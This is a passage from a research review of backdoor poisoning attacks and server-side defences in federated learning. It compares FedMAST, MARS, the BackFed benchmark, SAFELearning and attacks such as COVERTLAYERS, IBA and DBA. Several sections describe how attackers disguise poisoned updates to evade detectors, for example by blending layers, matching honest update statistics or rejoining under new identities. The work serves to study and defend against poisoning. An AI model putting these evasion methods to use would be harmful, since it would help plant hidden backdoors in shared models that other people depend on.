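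Clean accuracy under FedMAST was between 94.0 and 95.8 per cent, which is surprisingly high for such a small network. The ResNet-20 that Tol and colleagues attacked, also with about 0.27 million weights, started at 91.8 per cent. In the gradient alignment run, the model had already reached 95.7 per cent before the attack began in round 20. It had probably had a lot of training before the experiment, and honest updates to a well-trained model may be small and easy to tell from malicious ones.

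### Gradient alignment and the displacement claim

FedMAST rejects an update if at least two of its three structural scores are too high, or if its spectral score is too high. The table shows the share of malicious updates that exceeded each score's threshold, before the server combined the scores. The three structural scores missed almost all malicious updates from the gradient alignment attack.

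| Attack | Round score (%) | Paired features (%) | Past updates (%) | Spectral score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 74.5 |
| Critical layers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 28.0 |
| Gradient alignment | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 89.0 |
| 3DFed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In a separate test, removing the spectral score meant that the server caught 29.6 per cent of gradient-aligned updates instead of 99.7 per cent, and the attack's success rate rose from 1.2 to 24.1 per cent. When the server used the same singular values without their signs or history, it caught 34.6 per cent. The running record is therefore essential against this attack.

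This is good evidence for using several kinds of measurement, but weaker evidence that hiding one sign creates another, because Neurotoxin also has a strong spectral signal even though its structural signs are not hidden. A better test would increase the disguise step by step and check whether the spectral score rises as the structural scores fall.

### COVERTLAYERS

Subramanian and colleagues also designed COVERTLAYERS, an attack for an attacker who knows how FedMAST works. It starts from critical-layer poisoning. The attacker trains several honest models to estimate what normal updates look like, then blends the poisoned layers with their honest versions, keeping 70 per cent of the poison. Next, the attacker adds noise to the other layers so that the change looks less concentrated, turns the update 15 per cent of the way towards the honest average, and brings its norm closer to the honest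 median. If the backdoor loses more than half its strength, the attacker relaxes these steps.

Over the last 100 rounds, COVERTLAYERS succeeded 0.95 per cent of the time under FedMAST, compared with 26.2 per cent under FLAME, 98.7 under AlignIns and 99.8 under Multi-Krum. FedMAST rejected every malicious update.

But the attack did not hide the structural signs it was meant to hide. Between 99.8 and 100 per cent of its updates still exceeded each structural threshold, about the same as for ordinary critical-layer poisoning. The share with a high spectral score rose from 28.0 to 51.5 per cent, which fits the displacement claim, but this spectral evidence added to the structural signs instead of replacing them.

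A stronger attacker would include FedMAST's scores in the training objective. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks on the spectral record and attackers who change identity for future work. Changing identity may be the easier attack, because the spectral test starts at a client's fifth appearance, and an attacker who can rejoin under a new name after four appearances avoids it. Even without rejoining, a client that takes part in one round in ten needs about 50 rounds to reach five appearances. FedMAST is also incompatible with secure aggregation.

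A clean history matters less against simple attacks. In a test without a clean history, constrain-and-scale attackers got past FedMAST in the first two rounds, but it rejected all 98 of their later updates. Against gradient alignment, removing the history components let about a third of malicious updates through.

### The same honest clients, again and again

FedMAST wrongly rejects some honest clients' updates far more often than others'. Across the six experiments, five clients supplied 6.5 per cent of the honest updates but received a third of the wrongful rejections, and the server rejected 69.2 per cent of their updates. When Subramanian and colleagues made the data more uneven under gradient alignment, the overall false positive rate was between 24 and 29 per cent, but the five worst-affected clients had 82 to 93 per cent of their updates rejected.

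Excluding these clients barely reduced clean accuracy, perhaps because their mix of classes was similar to that of the other clients. Excluding clients with rarer data would do more harm, though average accuracy might not show it.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, reduce false alarms in decentralised learning by comparing suspected triggers. Each client tries to reconstruct a trigger from the models it receives, then asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. The reconstructed patterns tend to be similar if the backdoor is real and are unrelated if it is a false alarm. The method does not depend on how many weights changed, but it is designed for small trigger patches and needs several honest neighbours who can examine the same model.

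### MARS measures what a neuron can do

In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach from FedMAST, using a single measure that they consider closely tied to backdoors. A trigger works by making some neurons respond strongly to a small change in the input. MARS therefore estimates each neuron's "backdoor energy", which is how much the neuron's output can change per unit of change in its own input. In a fully connected layer, this is the length of the neuron's vector of incoming weights. The server can compute it without data or knowledge of the trigger.

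MARS keeps only the highest 5 per cent of energy values in each layer, because only a few neurons should carry the backdoor. Different attackers may use different neurons, so it compares clients using the Wasserstein distance, which ignores the position of each value. For two lists of equal length, this is the average absolute difference between their values after sorting both lists. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) is 0.4 from (5, 5, 3, 2, 2) and 2 from (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The server then divides the clients into two groups and keeps the group with lower energy, or keeps all clients if the groups are similar.

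This should catch a large change to a single weight. A neuron with 512 incoming weights of size 0.02 has an energy of 0.45, and raising one weight by 1 increases it to 1.12. But flipping the signs of any of those weights leaves the energy unchanged, because a vector's length does not depend on the signs of its entries. MARS could therefore detect F3BA's sign flips in a fully connected layer only through the effects of the training that accompanies them. In convolutional layers, the energy is calculated differently, and sign flips can change it.

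On CIFAR-10, with four attackers among the 20 clients in each round, MARS caught every malicious update from 3DFed and two other attacks and rejected no honest updates. The attack success rates were about 10 per cent, the level expected by chance because the test included pictures from the target class, so they can't be compared with FedMAST's 1 per cent.

MARS was also tested against attackers who add a penalty for high energy to their training. A weak penalty made no difference. With a stronger one, the malicious models had lower energy than the honest ones, so MARS kept the attackers and rejected nearly all the honest clients. The attack success rate was 100 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 10 per cent, as it would if the model assigned every picture to the target class. A server would notice the drop in accuracy immediately.

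Wan and colleagues instead keep the larger group, which stopped the attack at every penalty they tried. However, a majority rule cannot work when 95 per cent of clients are malicious, as the original rule did. The attackers in these tests also aimed for the lowest possible energy and overshot the level of honest clients. Wan and colleagues did not test an attacker who aims to match that level.

### An attacker who sees the honest updates

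Fenaux and colleagues describe such an attack in *Hammer and Anvil*. The attacker spreads the backdoor over more weights and trains to minimise the Wasserstein distance between its energies and those of honest clients. They did not run this attack or the one they describe on AlignIns. Of the 13 defences they count as broken, they attacked seven in experiments and reasoned that the other six would fail in similar ways.

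Their attacker is deliberately stronger than a real one is likely to be. It knows the defence and all its settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, this attacker needed one malicious client to break Krum and two to break FLAME, with a success rate of 55.6 per cent.

The Multi-Metrics defence scores each update by combining two kinds of distance with the cosine, and keeps the 30 per cent of updates with the lowest scores. This score is differentiable, so an attacker can train its updates to lower their own scores and raise those of honest clients. Four malicious clients were enough for the attack to reach a success rate of 98.9 per cent. Combining measurements raised the number of malicious clients needed but did not prevent the attack. Fenaux and colleagues expect MESAS to fail in the same way, though its counts and extremes are harder to optimise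 and they could not obtain its code. Most of FedMAST's features are also differentiable, but an attacker would have to estimate the defence's stored history.

They retrain on clean data to erase any weak backdoor the detector misses. This does not require the hidden evidence to reappear anywhere. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with eight attackers among 20 clients.

| Detector | Success without retraining (%) | Success with retraining (%) | Clean accuracy with retraining (%) |
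|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 100.0 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.3 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

The improvement is large, but Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as unbroken if the backdoor's success rate stays below 50 per cent, and a backdoor that works a third of the time could still be dangerous. Clean accuracy was also lower than the 84.6 per cent of an undefended model under the same attack. Some combinations also fail. With norm clipping as the first step, four attackers still reached a success rate of 67.9 per cent after retraining.

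Fenaux and colleagues tested these combinations with the same attacks they had designed for the detectors alone. They argue that no better attack exists, since the best strategy against both parts is to make $\delta$, the distance from honest updates, as large as the detector allows. But Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted longer because of which weights they changed, so two updates with the same $\delta$ need not be equally easy to erase. Ordinary Neurotoxin failed against the combinations, with success rates below 4 per cent. Fenaux and colleagues did not test an attacker who both sees the honest updates and chooses weights that retraining is unlikely to change.

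## How the test conditions change the answer

Abacha and colleagues found that FLAME flagged nearly every malicious update on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues, using the same dataset, found that it flagged only 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates from an attack with an ordinary fixed trigger. Differences in how the studies set up their attackers probably explain much of the gap. In the first study, attackers made up a fifth of the clients and trained for more passes than honest clients did. In the second, they made up a tenth, and fewer than a third of their training pictures carried the trigger.

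### A benchmark with one set of rules

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark, BackFed, because studies differ in how unevenly they divide the data, how many clients are malicious, and whether attackers take part once, at fixed intervals or continuously. The first version, from July 2025, includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. It covers CIFAR-10, MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, which the experimenters divide among simulated clients, and three datasets already divided by person: handwriting from 3,550 people, tweets from about 660,000 users and Reddit comments from about 83,000.

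In the main tests, the attacker controls 10 per cent of the clients and the server selects clients at random. On CIFAR-10, ten of 100 clients take part in each round, the Dirichlet parameter is 0.5 and the network is ResNet-18. Before each attack, the model trains for 300 rounds under the defence, because a rule such as clipping also changes later honest updates. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without attackers.

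BackFed offers little direct evidence about attacks that change only a few weights. Only two of its attacks, the attack on critical layers and Neurotoxin, restrict which part of the model changes, and Neurotoxin can still change most of the weights. The tests of defences include neither attack and instead use five kinds of data poisoning that can change the whole model.

Dao and colleagues also found errors in other researchers' published code. Most attack code adds the trigger after preparing the picture for the network, whereas a real attacker has to put it in the original picture. A3FL's code allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and correcting this made the attack much less effective. 3DFed's code miscalculated distances in DeepSight, which made that defence miss malicious updates. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that BackFed may have errors too, and give FLAME's sensitivity to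 its clustering settings as an example.

In the revised version, Dao and colleagues report that most attacks need so much training time that a server could block them with a deadline. A deadline would hinder some attacks on few weights more than others. Fang and Chen note that F3BA's sign flips take almost no extra time, but an attacker who targets critical layers has to find them by training two models and testing the layers one by one.

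### One round or many

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack period. In the one-round test, the attackers scale up their updates, as in model replacement. In the repeated tests, they train on poisoned data whenever the server selects them. A3FL and IBA optimise their triggers.

| Rule | Fixed trigger, one round (%) | Fixed trigger, repeated (%) | A3FL, repeated (%) | IBA, repeated (%) |
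|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Sign voting | 0.0 | 11.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

The trimmed mean stopped the one-round attack but did worse than plain averaging against the repeated one, while Krum did the opposite. Dao and colleagues explain that scaled updates are easy to tell from honest ones, whereas lightly poisoned updates hardly differ from them. They say Krum failed against the one-round attack because the scaled updates were close to one another, which made Krum favour them. On FEMNIST, though, Krum held the one-round attack to 0.6 per cent.

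The length of a test matters most for attacks that work slowly. In the earlier example with ten clients, an attacker needed about 350 rounds to raise a weight by 0.05 under median aggregation, so a test of 100 rounds would count that attack as a failure.

None of the aggregation rules reliably stopped the optimised triggers. IBA succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time under every rule on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. Sign voting did best against IBA, but it is still a poor choice. Attack success rates under sign voting varied widely around their averages, and on CIFAR-10 all five attacks reached 100 per cent at some point. Sign voting also produced a less accurate model even without attackers. In BackFed's FEMNIST results, that model was only 27.9 per cent accurate, compared with 74.8 per cent under averaging.

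IBA's trigger worked up to 60 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything. The trigger is partly an adversarial example, like some of those in bit-flip attacks, and a server cannot remove that part of its effect by filtering updates. Multi-Krum was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round and caught 81.8 per cent of IBA's updates, but the attack still succeeded every time. Multi-Krum did about as well against IBA as against the fixed trigger, although Dao and colleagues write that detection fell to near-random or ineffective levels against optimised triggers.

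### When the attackers take part together

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later presents the whole trigger to the finished model. DBA's inventors reported that splitting the trigger made the backdoor harder to notice and helped it last longer. In their tests, the malicious clients always took part in the same rounds.

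When Fang and Chen let the server select clients at random, DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet even without a defence. In their larger test, where 40 of 100 clients took part in each round, all four attackers would have been selected together in only about 2.3 per cent of rounds.

Dao and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested DBA against a fixed trigger with the same number of pixels. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, DBA succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time and the fixed trigger 58.2 per cent. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2 and 65.2 per cent. When they made the attackers take part together again, DBA succeeded more often and lasted longer, which is good evidence that the original result depended on how clients were selected.

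Coordination also matters when attackers choose which weights to change. In BackFed, the durability of Neurotoxin and of Chameleon, another attack designed to last, depended on whether the attackers trained on the same data. Dao and colleagues explain that attackers with different data choose different weights. Together they change more of the model, including parts that honest clients use, so those clients' training erases the backdoor sooner. An attack that changes few weights in each client's update may therefore change many more in the global model.

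F3BA could have a similar problem, because its attackers score the weights against the last global model they received. Under random selection, the attackers receive those models in different rounds, so they may choose different weights to flip. Fang and Chen's results already include any effect this has on the attack.

### How many attackers are realistic

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that most research assumes far too many attackers. Google's keyboard app, which learns from its users' phones, has about a billion installations. Some papers assume that an attacker controls 25 per cent of the clients, which for this app would mean 250 million phones.

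Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to compromise up to 0.1 per cent of clients if they can only tamper with a client's data, and up to 0.01 per cent if they control the device and can send any update. These limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions with specialists, not measurements. The lower limit applies to an attacker who flips signs, replaces a subnetwork or poisons selected layers, because these attacks require control of the device. For the keyboard app, that is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 each.

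The table shows how often at least one attacker would take part in a round. The percentages follow from the numbers of clients, assuming random selection in every row except the first. Shejwalkar and colleagues used at most fifty clients per round in their tests with many devices.

| Setting | Clients per round | Malicious share of all clients (%) | Rounds with an attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
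| Zhuang and colleagues, main tests | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Fang and Chen, larger test | 40 | 4 | 88 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 67 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data only | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, full control | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

When an attacker takes part in only one round in 200, small changes accumulate very slowly. If the attacker raises a weight by 0.05 and the server averages 50 updates, the weight in the global model rises by 0.001. Raising it by the full 0.05 would take fifty such contributions, or about 10,000 rounds, and honest training could undo the change between contributions.

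Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Under plain averaging, attackers with full control of 0.01 per cent of the clients reduced accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent. With robust rules, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious, and a simple norm limit worked as well as more elaborate methods.

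These results are weaker evidence about backdoors. An attack on overall accuracy has to overcome honest clients' training on ordinary inputs, but those clients rarely have pictures with the trigger, so their training does less to correct a backdoor. A single scaled update can also be enough to implant a backdoor under plain averaging, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed. A norm limit prevents this, but a durable backdoor might survive long gaps between attacks. In BackFed, some backdoors stayed above a 50 per cent success rate for nearly 300 rounds after the attackers left, though this followed 300 rounds of frequent attacks.

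The limits also apply only to systems with very large numbers of devices. When hospitals or banks train a model together, there may be at most 100 clients, and all of them take part in every round. One dishonest hospital among ten is 10 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this kind of attack is unlikely to be a major risk because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software, but they did not test this.

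Later researchers have been more willing to use random selection than to test with few attackers. Dao and colleagues kept the share of attackers at 10 per cent, and list this among the conditions that may not match real systems. FedMAST's tests had one to four attackers among the ten clients in each round.

### Data, learning rate and model size

The better detector on one dataset can be the worse one on another. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83.0 per cent of the malicious updates in BackFed and DeepSight caught 10.4 per cent. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught 26.3 per cent and DeepSight caught 93.7 per cent. How the data are divided could explain part of this difference, but the two tests also used different networks and different numbers of clients. The AlignIns results are clearer evidence that the division matters, because the same attacks that AlignIns stopped on IID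 data got past it on non-IID data.

The server learning rate affects how quickly a backdoor enters and leaves the model. At a rate of 0.1, the server applies a tenth of the average update, so attackers take longer to implant the backdoor, and honest clients take longer to remove it later. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate made a fixed-trigger backdoor slower to establish and more durable. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

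The learning rate may distort the comparison of aggregation rules. Under plain averaging, the repeated fixed-trigger backdoor reached 58.2 per cent and lasted 263 rounds after the attack. Under the trimmed mean, it reached 82.6 per cent but lasted only 20 rounds. This contrast resembles the one between a low and a high learning rate. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for defences that use one, but do not say which defences do. The trimmed mean may therefore look worse than averaging partly because its model changed faster.

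All the models in BackFed have fewer than 20 million weights, because phones have limited computing power. Size should matter for attacks that change only a few weights, since a defence that measures distance across the whole weight vector allows a larger change in a single weight when the model is larger. BackFed does not isolate this effect. Attacks on its two text models had success rates above 95 per cent, which persisted for 200 rounds after the attackers left. But those attackers poisoned all their training examples, so model size may not be the reason.

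### When the server sees only a sum

Most defences in these tests need access to each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose two clients want to send 3 and 5, they share the secret number 40, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first client adds 40 and sends 43. The second subtracts 40 and gets −35, which wraps around to 65, so it sends 65. The server adds the two messages and gets 108, which wraps around to 8, the correct sum. Neither message alone reveals the client's value. A real system does this for every weight. If a client goes offline, the others can jointly reconstruct its secrets so its random numbers don't remain in the sum.

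The server can still average, and Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only rule in deployed applications.

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) restores some detection by dividing the clients into random subgroups in every round. The server sees only the higher-order bits of each subgroup's sum, and no individual update. Zhang and colleagues choose these bits so that the subgroup sums reveal no more about a client than the global model does. The attackers don't know which clients are in each subgroup, so they cannot spread themselves evenly. If 100 clients form five equal subgroups, five attackers have about a 4 per cent chance of ending up with one in each.

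The server measures how far each subgroup's model is from the current global model. If $s_t$ is the standard deviation of these distances in round $t$, the server compares it with

$$\xi_t = \frac{\rho}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_{t-j},$$

which is the average over the previous $T$ rounds multiplied by a tolerance $\rho$. If $s_t$ is larger, the server replaces the most distant subgroup's model with the current global model and recalculates, repeating this until $s_t$ is below the threshold. Honest clients in a rejected subgroup lose their contribution for that round.

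Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in most cases when the share of attackers was low. They tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The method relies on attackers scaling up their updates. To replace the model, $m$ attackers among $N$ clients must multiply their changes by about

$$\frac{N}{\eta\,m},$$

where $\eta$ is the server learning rate. Five attackers among 100 clients need a factor of 20 when $\eta$ is 1, and 200 when it is 0.1.

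A modest change to a few weights would be much harder to detect. In the earlier example, where honest updates have norm 1 and are at right angles to one another, the sum of ten has norm 3.16. If one of the ten clients raises 100 weights by 0.05, the norm rises only to 3.20. Raising them by 0.5, which gives the attacker the full effect in one round, increases it to 5.92. The server could detect the second attack but would probably miss the first, especially since it has access to only the higher-order bits.

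Zhang and colleagues argue from preliminary experiments that even attackers who return round after round must scale their updates by some minimum amount. BackFed provides evidence against this. Its repeated attackers used poisoned training rather than model replacement, and their fixed-trigger backdoor still worked 58.2 per cent of the time under averaging and 48.9 per cent under clipping. But these attackers controlled a tenth of the clients, so the assumption may still hold when attackers are much rarer.
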